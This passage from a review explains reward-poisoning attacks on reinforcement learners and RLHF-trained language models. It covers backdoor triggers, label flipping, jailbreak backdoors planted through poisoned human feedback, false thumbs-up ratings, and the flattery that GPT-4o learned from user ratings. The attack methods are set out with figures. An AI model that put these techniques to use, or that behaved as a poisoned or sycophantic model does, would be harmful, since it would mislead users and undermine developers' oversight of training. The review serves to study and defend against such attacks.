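Xu and colleagues also tested reversing the sign of rewards, an attack that other researchers had used to measure robustness. When limited to 1% of steps, this attack left TD3 with a score of 3,157 on Hopper, compared with 159 under action evasion. A learner that withstands sign reversal may therefore still be easy to attack in other ways.

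### How small the changes were

An attack that alters only 1% of steps can still make a large change at each one. For each task, the next table compares the largest single change with the gap between the best and worst average reward per step. It also compares the limit on changes within an episode with the gap between the best and worst total reward.

| Task | Gap in average reward per step | Largest single change | Single change divided by gap | Episode limit as a share of the gap in total reward |
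|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 1 | 5 | 5.0 | 100% |
| LunarLander | 1.2 | 4 | 3.3 | 67% |
| MountainCar | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 200% |
| Acrobot | 0.8 | 4 | 5.0 | 125% |
| HalfCheetah | 12 | 42 | 3.5 | 53% |
| Hopper | 4 | 25 | 6.3 | 63% |
| Walker2d | 5 | 25 | 5.0 | 50% |
| Swimmer | 0.12 | 0.8 | 6.7 | 67% |

Xu and colleagues say they limited how much the attacker could change an episode's rewards to less than the difference in total reward between the best and worst policies. By their own figures, however, the limit was not below that difference in CartPole, MountainCar or Acrobot. In MountainCar, it was twice the difference.

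The Hopper attack still looks modest when measured by its total change to the rewards. One per cent of 600,000 steps is 6,000, and at 25 each the changes add up to at most 150,000. That is at most about 7% of the roughly 2.1 million that a fully trained agent would earn over the same number of steps.

Whether the budget would be small for a real attacker depends on how the attacker gets access to the rewards. Xu and colleagues have in mind a user who deliberately gives false feedback, but such a user may supply only a tiny fraction of all the feedback and might be unable to give 6,000 false rewards. The false rewards would also have to look valid. CartPole gives a reward of 1 at every step, so a penalty of 5 produces a reward of −4, which the task never gives and a simple check would catch.

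The attacker could make smaller changes by also raising the rewards for the actions it wants. But Xu and colleagues point out that it would then have to alter the rewards at far more steps, because the agent takes those actions most of the time, as in the lever task.

### What access to the simulator provides

The attacker in these experiments knows nothing about the environment's rewards, but the experimenters used knowledge of them to set up the attack. They based the largest change on the best and worst scores in each task, some of which they estimated by training agents without an attack. For the robots, they also chose in each case how close two actions must be to count as similar. An attacker without this information might choose a penalty too small to have any effect.

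Anyone with a copy of the simulator could calculate these numbers and train an expert agent in advance. Xu and colleagues found that action evasion usually did much more damage when it penalised an expert's actions instead of arbitrary ones. In one comparison on Swimmer, an agent earned 30.07 per episode without an attack, 14.75 when the attacker penalised arbitrary actions, and −2.16 when the attacker penalised an expert's actions.

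In the same comparison, an earlier attack by Sun, Huo and Huang, which requires knowledge of the learning algorithm, reduced the reward only to 25.49 and took 52 times as long to compute. But the limit allowed a typical change of 1 per step, in a task whose best average reward is about 0.12 per step. The result is therefore weak evidence about which attack is better under a tighter limit.

The label "black-box" covers only the information an attack uses while it runs, not the information used to prepare it. All eight tasks are public, so an attacker with access to the simulator could learn much of what a black-box attack is supposed not to know. With a private task, such as a company's own recommender, an attacker might have no copy to practise on. The experiments don't show how often an attack would succeed if the attacker had to set its penalty without practising first.

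These attacks also cannot make an agent learn a specific behaviour chosen by the attacker. Xu and Singh proposed a targeted attack for this purpose in 2023. The same group later described it as achieving its goal with a limited budget and no knowledge of the environment or algorithm.

### Attacks on stored data

An attacker who edits a stored dataset cannot influence which actions the agent tries. Xu, Gumaste and Singh regard this as a basic obstacle in *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack Against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), because the records still contain examples of good behaviour however false the rewards are. Many algorithms that learn from stored data are also pessimistic, meaning they avoid behaviour the records don't cover.

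The attacker can read and edit the dataset but doesn't know the learning algorithm and can't watch training. The study limits both the largest change to any reward and the sum of all changes. Ma and colleagues measured edit size in both ways, but their attacker knew how the learner would use the data.

The attacker looks for good and bad policies among those the records cover, then changes the rewards so that the bad ones appear good and the good ones bad. Xu and colleagues prove that the attack succeeds if some bad policy appears better than every good one by more than the learner's margin of error. The records must cover that bad policy, so the attacker has few bad policies to choose from if the data came only from competent behaviour. A dataset that mixes good and bad driving, for instance, would be easier to exploit than one recorded entirely by experts.

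In experiments on D4RL, a public collection of datasets for simulated tasks, the attack worked in most cases against several leading algorithms. It did much more damage than reversing the signs of randomly chosen rewards, the usual test of robustness in this area. "Universal" in the title refers to all learners that find a nearly optimal policy among those the records cover, but the experiments could test only a few such learners.

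### Hidden triggers

In a hidden-trigger attack, also called a backdoor attack, the agent behaves normally until a certain pattern appears in its observations, then takes an action the attacker has chosen. Ordinary testing is unlikely to include this pattern, so the agent can pass every test and remain under the attacker's control.

*SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) assumes that the attacker has broken into the machine that trains the agent. The attacker sees each completed episode and can alter the recorded observations and rewards before the agent learns from them. The attacker has more access than a user who gives false feedback, but doesn't need a model of the environment.

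Rathbun and colleagues attacked agents that learned with PPO in six tasks, including two Atari games, a car race and Bitcoin trading. On average over three runs, the agents took the attacker's action 100% of the time when the pattern was present, and earned at least 96.5% of the normal reward when it was absent. The attacker altered fewer than 0.05% of training steps, and only 0.0006% in the trading task. To keep these shares low, the researchers measured the attack's success rate throughout training and altered steps only when that rate fell below 100%. An attacker would therefore need to be able to test the agent repeatedly.

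The 96.5% figure comes from a robot-car task with only three runs and a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points, so the true loss of performance could be noticeably larger or close to zero.

Earlier attacks used a fixed bonus and penalty whenever the pattern appeared. Rathbun and colleagues proved that this cannot always work, whatever the size of the bonus. In one of their two examples, the agent still prefers another action if the discount factor is above 0.5. In the other, it learns to take a slower route to collect more bonuses, so its normal performance suffers. SleeperNets instead changes rewards by an amount that depends on what the agent can expect to earn later. These changes can therefore grow without limit, and Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge that a defender looking for unusual rewards might notice them.

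### Hidden triggers with valid rewards

*Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2025) examines attacks in which every false reward must lie within the task's normal range. Many training programs already enforce such a range by replacing any reward outside it with the nearest permitted value.

They proved with a small example that changing rewards may then not be enough. An agent can end the episode at once for a reward of 0, or continue and receive 1 at every later step. Continuing is worth 9 with a discount factor of 0.9, and 99 with a discount factor of 0.99. The attacker wants the agent to end the episode whenever the pattern appears. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the attacker can offer at most 1 for ending the episode, so the agent continues.

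The proof assumes the attacker cannot change rewards where the pattern is absent. Without this restriction, the attacker could report a reward of 0 for all the later steps, but the agent would then no longer be rewarded for continuing in normal use either, and the tampering would be obvious. Rangi and colleagues' example with states A and B relies on a similar restriction.

Rathbun and colleagues' new attack also falsifies the record of the agent's actions to get around the limit, so it is more than reward poisoning. They compared it with SleeperNets and an older attack, TrojDRL, in seven tasks, restricting all three to valid rewards. The table gives the average success rate over five runs at the larger of two budgets for each task.

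| Task | Limit on steps altered | New attack | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| CAGE-2 (network defence) | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Highway merging | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Robot car | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |

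This retests the 2024 results under harder conditions, though it is not an independent replication because the same research group developed SleeperNets. On highway merging, SleeperNets' success rate fell from 100% to 1.5%. The earlier study's comparisons on that task used false rewards as large as 40, whereas agents in the later study earned only about 15 over a whole episode, so the earlier success evidently depended on rewards that a range check would have removed.

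Altering more steps didn't always help the attacker. On Frogger, SleeperNets succeeded 45.9% of the time when it could alter up to 0.1% of steps, but never when the limit was 0.3%. The task mattered at least as much as the limit. Breakout was easy to attack, probably because a player can often stand still for several steps without penalty, so the agent loses little reward by taking the attacker's chosen action. In highway merging, that action often causes a crash, which ends the episode and all further reward.

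In normal use, agents under the new attack mostly scored about as well as those under the older attacks. On Pacman they scored lower, 583 compared with about 670, although the results varied a lot between runs.

When Rathbun and colleagues did not alter the recorded actions, the new attack's success rate on CAGE-2 stayed below 5%. A range check combined with a trustworthy log of the agent's actions might therefore stop many attacks of this kind. They also tested a published defence that cleans each observation to remove the trigger. It reduced the success rate to 18% with an ordinary trigger, but no setting of the defence worked well against a trigger designed with it in mind. They conclude that no existing defence is immediately applicable to their attack, but this broad claim rests largely on that experiment.

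The share of steps altered is a poor measure of how hard such an attack would be in practice. The main difficulty is breaking into the training machine. Once inside, an attacker could alter 1% of the steps about as easily as 0.001%. Keeping the share low mainly helps to avoid detection. Rathbun and colleagues recommend isolating training systems, which makes them harder to break into.

### Training an agent against simulated attackers

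Banihashem and colleagues' defence works backwards from the assumption that the attacker made the smallest possible edit. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* instead trains the agent on examples of attacks, in which the attacker falsifies the record of recent rewards that the agent relies on while in use.

The experiments use a contamination model, in which each reward has a fixed probability of coming from the attacker instead of the environment. In the main tests this probability is 40%. The attacker sees the true reward and tries to

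minimise (the agent's total true reward) + 10 × (any excess over the budget)

In the bandit version, the budget limits the Euclidean norm of the vector of reward changes, which has one entry per arm. The attacker may exceed this limit if the extra damage outweighs the penalty. A similar penalty applies if the false rewards vary too much at random.

The bandits have five arms with average rewards between 0 and 1, and the attacker has a budget of 3. An attacker who uses the whole budget on one arm lowers that arm's apparent average by 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, which is more than the largest possible gap between two arms. A learner that averages its rewards can therefore rank the wrong arm highest. Since only 40% of the rewards are corrupted, an agent with information about what attacks look like may do better.

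Training uses 200 tasks at once, each with its own attacker. The attackers learn to reduce the agent's true reward, while the agent learns to pick the best arm from the false record. The agent then faces new tasks and attackers from a separate training run. The following table gives the regret over 500 pulls. An agent that chose at random would have an average regret of about 167.

| Learner | Attackers trained against it | Random changes | No attack |
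|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trained against attackers | 24.2 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
| Same kind of agent without this training | 59.4 | 37.2 | 11.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 94.3 | 34.2 | 8.7 |
| Robust Thompson sampling | 92.5 | 33.9 | 10.2 |
| UCB | 88.1 | 38.1 | 16.0 |
| Robust UCB | 82.5 | 31.8 | 15.8 |

Training against attackers cut the agent's regret under attack by more than half, but slightly raised its regret when nobody attacked. The two robust algorithms barely improved on the ordinary ones, even though the experimenters tuned them to this setting. However, the agent trained against attackers had the highest regret under random changes, and did worse against these than against attackers trained to defeat it. It seems to have learned to undo a particular style of attack instead of becoming robust to false rewards in general.

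An agent trained only against non-adaptive attackers had a regret of 88.1 when it faced adaptive ones, about the same as Thompson sampling's 90.2. Training against adaptive attackers reduced its regret against them to 37.1, but raised its regret from 13.8 to 21.3 when there was no attack. A designer therefore has to predict what kind of attacker the agent will face.

The largest gain came in linear bandits, where all the tasks share the same features. The specially trained agent had a regret of about 2.5 against its own attackers, compared with about 35 for both an ordinary linear algorithm and a robust one. The agent without the special training had seen the same kinds of task but had a regret of about 71, so familiarity with the tasks alone doesn't explain the gain.

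The advantage was smaller in a grid where the agent looks for the better of two goals. The specially trained agent earned 242 against attackers trained to defeat it, compared with 144 for the ordinary version and 229 for natural policy gradient, a standard algorithm given 100 episodes of practice first. Without an attack, it earned 267 and the ordinary version earned 307, so the special training reduced the reward by about 13%. In a task where the agent navigates from images, it earned 105 under attack and PPO earned 84, but none of those attackers had trained against PPO.

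The method also needs someone to supply the best actions during training. When the experimenters replaced 30% of them with the second-best arm, the agent's regret under attack rose from 24.2 to 41.2. The best action is easy to supply in a simulated bandit, but for many real tasks nobody knows it. Because the method relies on clean tasks and correct actions during training, it does not protect against an attacker who has already broken into the training machine, as in the hidden-trigger attacks.

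## Rewards that come from people: language-model experiments and deployed systems

In a simulated task, a program computes the reward, so an attacker has to intercept the reward before it reaches the learner. No program can directly measure how good a chatbot's answer is, so developers derive rewards from people's judgements. Someone may therefore be able to distort the chatbot's training just by judging dishonestly.

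### From judgements to rewards

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) divides reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) into four stages. Developers first train a language model on example conversations. The model then writes two answers to each of many prompts, and a person picks the better one. Next, the developers train a second network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers people preferred. Finally, the language model answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm such as PPO adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. In reinforcement-learning terms, the prompt is the state, the answer is the action and the score is the reward.

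Reward models usually assume that people choose between answers A and B as follows:

probability of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

where r is the reward. If 100 people compare the same two answers and 80 prefer A, the difference in reward that fits best is ln(80/20), or about 1.39. The last stage then maximises

expected reward − β × distance from the original model

The distance measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from the original model's, and β sets its weight. If the original model gave A and B equally often and β is 0.5, the trained model gives A 94% of the time.

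Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. As *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* recounts, the best policy for any set of rewards has a known formula, so a developer can run the formula backwards:

r(A) − r(B) = β × ln(new odds of A against B / original odds)

The developer can then fit the language model to the comparisons directly. In the example, this also gives 94%. Another method, KTO, learns from ratings of single answers, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

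An attacker who supplies judgements cannot add a chosen amount to a reward. If 80 of 100 comparisons favour A over B, reversing 31 of them leaves 49 votes for A and 51 for B, and the trained model gives A only 48% of the time. An attacker who can only add comparisons needs 61 to put B ahead. Because each false judgement has a limited effect, the attacker's effort is naturally measured by the number of false judgements, or by the accounts, working hours and money needed to supply them.

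### How many labels must an attacker flip?

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, published in May 2026, studies an attacker who has a complete stored set of comparisons. The attacker can reverse any of them but cannot add new ones or rewrite the answers. The learner uses DPO, and its policies are log-linear: each answer has a fixed list of features, and its probability depends on a weighted sum of them. The attacker knows all this and wants to

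minimise the number of reversed comparisons

subject to the condition that the trained policy is close enough to the target policy.

This resembles Ma and colleagues' problem of editing stored rewards, but the attacker can only flip each label or leave it unchanged. Even deciding whether any set of flips would work is NP-hard.

The main theorem makes the problem more manageable. Training stops where the gradient of the loss, which shows how the loss changes with the weights, is zero. Flipping a label shifts that gradient by β times the difference between the two answers' features, whatever the current weights are. The attacker can therefore calculate the gradient g of the clean data at the target policy and look for flips that cancel it. Each list of features has a length of at most 1, so no flip shifts the gradient by more than 2β, and

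number of flips ≥ length of g / 2β

Suppose A and B each have a single feature, equal to 1 for A and −1 for B, and the attacker wants the model to give them equally often. The length of g is then 60β, so the attacker needs at least 30 flips, which is exactly the number that splits the 100 votes evenly.

The paper also gives conditions under which no attack with a given number of flips can succeed. These conditions hold when each flip has a small effect and different flips push the weights in different directions. A defender who worries about a particular target can check the conditions before training. An attack may still be impossible even if the conditions don't hold.

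Two methods search for the flips. One uses lattice reduction, a technique for finding short combinations of vectors, and is practical only for small datasets. The other picks one comparison at a time and is much faster. The experiments used between 20 and 401 comparisons, some of them artificial and some from a public dataset, Stanford Human Preferences:

| Comparisons | Flips planted | Source |
|---|---|---|
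| 20 | 5 | Artificial |
| 50 | 7 | Stanford Human Preferences |
| 401 | 10 | Stanford Human Preferences |

The researchers planted the flips, defined the target policy as whatever those flips produced, and then tested whether their methods could find them again. In one test, they planted seven flips among 50 comparisons. They chose that number themselves, so it is little evidence of how many flips a useful attack would need. Both methods found all seven, and the resulting policy was about 0.224 from the clean policy and 0.012 from the target, measured as the sum of absolute differences in probability. But the distance from the target hardly changed even when the lattice method missed most of the planted flips, so a small distance doesn't show that the method found the right ones.

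These experiments fitted weights to features from a frozen text encoder, and none trained a model that writes text. In a full language model, the effect of flipping a label changes as the model learns, and if the developer uses a reward model, a further stage of training separates the flipped labels from the final behaviour. The guarantees don't cover either case.

### Two attacks from 2023

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) poisoned the full process to make a language model write longer answers. Commercial services often charge by the token (a word or part of a word), so longer answers would cost users more. The attack, RankPoison, flips 5% of the labels in a dataset of 330,000 comparisons, or about 16,500 labels if the attack covers the whole set. It picks comparisons in which people preferred the much shorter answer, and avoids those where a flip would noticeably damage the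 model's safety training. The following results are for a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Labels flipped | Average answer length in tokens | Answers longer than the clean model's | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1 | – | 7.4% |
| 5%, picked at random | 73.5 | 57.1% | 13.7% |
| 5%, picked by RankPoison | 85.6 | 73.1% | 9.9% |

The random flips also came only from comparisons in which people preferred the shorter answer, so the gap between the bottom two rows shows the benefit of choosing carefully among suitable labels. Wang and colleagues say their attack preserves safety, although the share of harmful answers rose by about a third. They present the attacker as a dishonest annotator, but picking the best labels requires reading the whole dataset and consulting a reward model trained on clean data, which an ordinary annotator couldn't do.

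The attacker in Rando and Tramèr's study is closer to a real annotator. The attacker writes harmful prompts that contain a secret word and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The word is meant to become a hidden trigger, so that the finished model refuses harmful requests unless they contain it. Rando and Tramèr simulated this with about 42,500 comparisons from a public dataset and models of 7 and 13 billion parameters.

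The reward model was easy to corrupt. Without poisoning, the smaller version preferred the safe answer in 73% of test pairs. With 212 false labels, 0.5% of the total, it did so in only 42.5% of pairs that contained the secret word. With 5% false labels, the figure fell to 28%. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 74%, so a routine test would not have detected the poisoning.

The language model was harder to corrupt. For both model sizes, the trigger worked reliably only when at least 5% of the labels, or roughly 2,100, were false. A rate of 3% was enough if the developers ran the last stage twice or if the attacker targeted only one harmful topic. Rando and Tramèr call the 5% rate likely impractical and suggest that RLHF tolerates some false labels because honest annotators often disagree.

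Another reason may be that, in the last stage, the reward model can only reward answers that the language model actually gives. If a safe model almost never gives a harmful answer, even a badly corrupted reward model has little to reinforce. Zhang and colleagues' attacks on Q-learners face a similar delay when the agent rarely visits the state that matters. By contrast, Wang and colleagues' corrupted reward model favoured the longer answer in 50% of test pairs, up from 42%, yet the answers grew by more than a third. Every model sometimes writes a longer answer than usual, so training can reinforce longer answers from the start.

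Whether 5% is impractical depends on how many people do the labelling. If each annotator supplied 500 labels, 42,500 labels would take 85 people, and four or five of them could supply 5%. The study also assumes that nobody checks the labels, that the same person writes each prompt and judges the answers, and that the developers reuse the prompts in the last stage. The attack would be harder if a different person judged the answers.

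### Poisoning with a rating button

An attacker may not need to be an annotator. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) consider an ordinary user who can write prompts and press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but cannot write the model's answers. To get a false answer to approve, the attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and gives it a thumbs-up when it chooses the false one. In tests of the prompting step, GPT-5 gave the false answer 43% of the time, and two open models with 7 billion parameters did so 47% and 68% of the time.

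The researchers simulated a log of 2,000 ratings, 10% of them from the attacker, and used it to train one of the small models with KTO. They didn't poison GPT-5 or any other commercial model. One false claim concerned an invented animal called a wag. The model picked the false description in 5% of two-option questions before the attack and 51% after it. When the attacker's prompts also contained the question, the figure was 65%. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

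A model that guessed would pick the false option half the time, so the rise to 51% shows that the attack removed the model's tendency to reject the claim, but not that the model came to favour it. The 65% and a test with fake financial news, where the rate rose from 34% to 81%, are better evidence of a preference for the false option.

Open questions such as "What is a wag?" were much harder to poison. With up to 5,000 ratings, as many as 40% of them false, the model reverted to its earlier answers. Even 5,000 false ratings out of 10,000 produced the false claim in only 16% of answers. An attack on computer code was more effective, with 200 false ratings causing the model to leave out a standard security check in 60% of its programs. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to reinforce something a model already does sometimes than to teach it something new, which fits the contrast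 between longer answers and harmful ones in the 2023 studies.

DPO was harder to poison than KTO. With the same 200 false ratings, the false claim appeared in 11% of two-option questions and 5% of open answers. The 11% is far below KTO's 51%, although Hillel and colleagues call the effects comparable. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) also tested DPO, with an attacker who wanted models to criticise AI, unasked, whenever the subject came up. With 10% of the comparisons poisoned, the DPO-trained models did this in 30% of tests for Pythia and 7% for Qwen.

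*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* offers a likely explanation. DPO trains a model to make one answer more probable relative to another, but the preferred answer may still be improbable. If its probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the model has learned the false preference but will still hardly ever give that answer. Tests in which a model chooses between two given answers can therefore exaggerate how much its ordinary behaviour has changed.

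### Whether honest feedback dilutes false feedback

A popular service collects far more than 2,000 ratings, so Hillel and colleagues used their fake financial news to test whether the attack works when honest ratings greatly outnumber false ones. With 100 false ratings and 10,000 honest ones, the model picked the false headline 73% of the time. They conclude that success depends mainly on the number of false ratings and much less on their share of the total.

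Theoretical results seem to conflict with this. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* cites a 2025 analysis by Nika and colleagues, in which the number of comparisons an attacker must add grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

The bound on label flips suggests how both could be right. In the example with 100 votes, the attacker needs at least 30 flips. If 1,000 people compare the same two answers and split 800 to 200, the attacker needs at least 300. If the developer instead adds 10,000 comparisons about cooking to the original 100 votes, and their features are unrelated to the difference between A and B, they add nothing to the gradient the attacker must cancel, and the bound stays at 30. Honest feedback therefore protects the subjects it covers. Few honest users will rate an answer about an obscure company or an invented animal. Hillel and colleagues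 likewise suggest that honest ratings fail to cancel false ones because most honest ratings are about other things.

Attackers who can write prompts have an advantage here over those who can only flip stored labels, because they can create comparisons on the subject they are targeting instead of relying on existing ones.

### Tay

The experiments show what false judgements could do under assumed conditions. Papers on poisoning often cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay as a real case. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it offline within a day because of its offensive posts. In *Learning from Tay's Introduction*, published two days after the release, Microsoft vice-president Peter Lee wrote that some users had carried out a coordinated attack on a vulnerability the company had overlooked.

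Nothing public shows that Tay's attackers changed its rewards. Lee's account doesn't identify the vulnerability or mention a reward signal. Press reports at the time found that users got some of the worst posts by telling Tay to repeat their words, which a program can do without learning anything. Tay also made offensive remarks that were not direct repetitions, so it may have picked up some material from its conversations, but copying what people say is different from adjusting to a reward.

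### What a false review costs

Sellers have a clear motive to buy reviews, and there is some evidence of what they pay. According to research that Zeng and colleagues cite, Amazon sellers who refund purchases in return for five-star reviews sometimes pay a commission as well. The refund costs the seller less than its full amount, because the seller has also received the money from the sale.

Suppose a product sells for $20, the marketplace keeps $3, and making and delivering it costs $6. The seller receives $17, refunds the reviewer $20 and bears the $6 cost of the product, so the review costs $9. A one-star review of a rival's $20 product costs the full $20 if the reviewer has to buy it, and the rival keeps the proceeds.

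When good and bad reviews cost the same, Zeng and colleagues' best attack uses about two-thirds of its fake records for promotion. At these invented prices, two-thirds of the money would still go to promotion, but it would buy more than four good reviews for every bad one. The price difference gives sellers a reason to praise their own products, even when disparaging rivals more would be the better strategy in a theory that counts only records.

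An attack can cost more than it earns even if its cost grows more slowly than training time. In the earlier example with a million rounds, the attacker needed about 60,000 fake records. If each required a purchased review, the attack would cost about $700,000 at the same prices, or 70 cents for every recommendation it secured.

Feedback that requires no purchase is much less expensive. At one rating a minute, submitting the 200 false ratings in Hillel and colleagues' experiments would take a little over three hours. A service that limits ratings per account would force the attacker to obtain more accounts, and one that accepts ratings only from paying customers would force the attacker to pay.

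### User ratings and the GPT-4o rollback

An incident at OpenAI in 2025 shows that ratings from ordinary users can affect the reward used to train a deployed chatbot. On 25 April the company updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

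A second account, OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, said more specifically that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

This can happen even when every rating is sincere. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while users rate them 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the reward, the candid answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.58. If ratings make up half, the candid answer scores 0.65 and the flattering one 0.70, so the model learns to flatter.

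In reward-shaping terms, OpenAI added a bonus that depended on the answer. A potential-based bonus for a single exchange would have been the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it couldn't have changed which answer was best.

Ratings also affected the decision to release the update. OpenAI tests promising models on a small number of users and looks at their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers, and how they use the service. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some of the company's testers felt the model was slightly off, but the favourable results from users persuaded the company to release it. Because the same kind of feedback had helped to train the model, the user test was a less independent check than it looked.

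OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including some to memory and to how fresh the data was, may have combined to produce the flattery. There is no sign of an attacker. The case is also little help in estimating how much influence one dishonest user would have, because many users presumably tended to reward flattery and so pushed the model in the same direction.

### Who can reach the reward channel

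People with different roles can interfere with the rewards in very different ways:

| Person | Can do | Usually cannot do | Natural measure of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot user | Choose prompts and rate the answers | Write the answers or see which ratings the developer uses | Ratings and accounts |
| Paid annotator | Judge answers and sometimes write prompts | See or change other people's judgements | Labels, or share of the workforce |
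| Buyer of reviews | Add valid ratings for chosen products | Change genuine ratings or go outside the scale | Money |
| Someone who can edit the stored data | Read the dataset and reverse any label | See how later training will turn out | Labels changed |
| Intruder on the training machine | Read the learner's state and overwrite any reward | Rely on staying unnoticed | Effort and risk of discovery |

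Much of the theory assumes an attacker with the powers in the bottom two rows. For example, the attacks with the lowest running totals replace the genuine reward for every action the attacker doesn't want. But a user can disapprove of unwanted answers only in their own conversations, and can't change the ratings that other users send to the developer.

Outsiders must also stay within the rating scale, so theory that assumes bounded rewards is more relevant to them than theory that allows changes of any size.

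Users can't read a model's weights, but they can query it as often as the service allows and so learn a good deal about its policy. Hillel and colleagues' attacker needs little more than that. Such an attacker can also adapt, though slowly, because developers retrain their models only occasionally, not after every rating.

All the language-model experiments assume that the developer does not filter out the false feedback before training. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards that outside researchers cannot test, and say they have informed major providers of the attack.

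No documented attack on a deployed system clearly fits the formal model, in which someone deliberately changes a learner's rewards to make it adopt a target policy, and succeeds. Tay had attackers but no known reward signal, and although users influenced the reward that GPT-4o learned from, nobody is known to have attacked it. Purchased reviews come closest, because sellers pay for false ratings to promote a particular product. However, there is no public evidence that a recommender trained on those ratings and changed its behaviour because of them. A marketplace could look for that evidence by retraining its recommender without the reviews it knows to be false and comparing the results.
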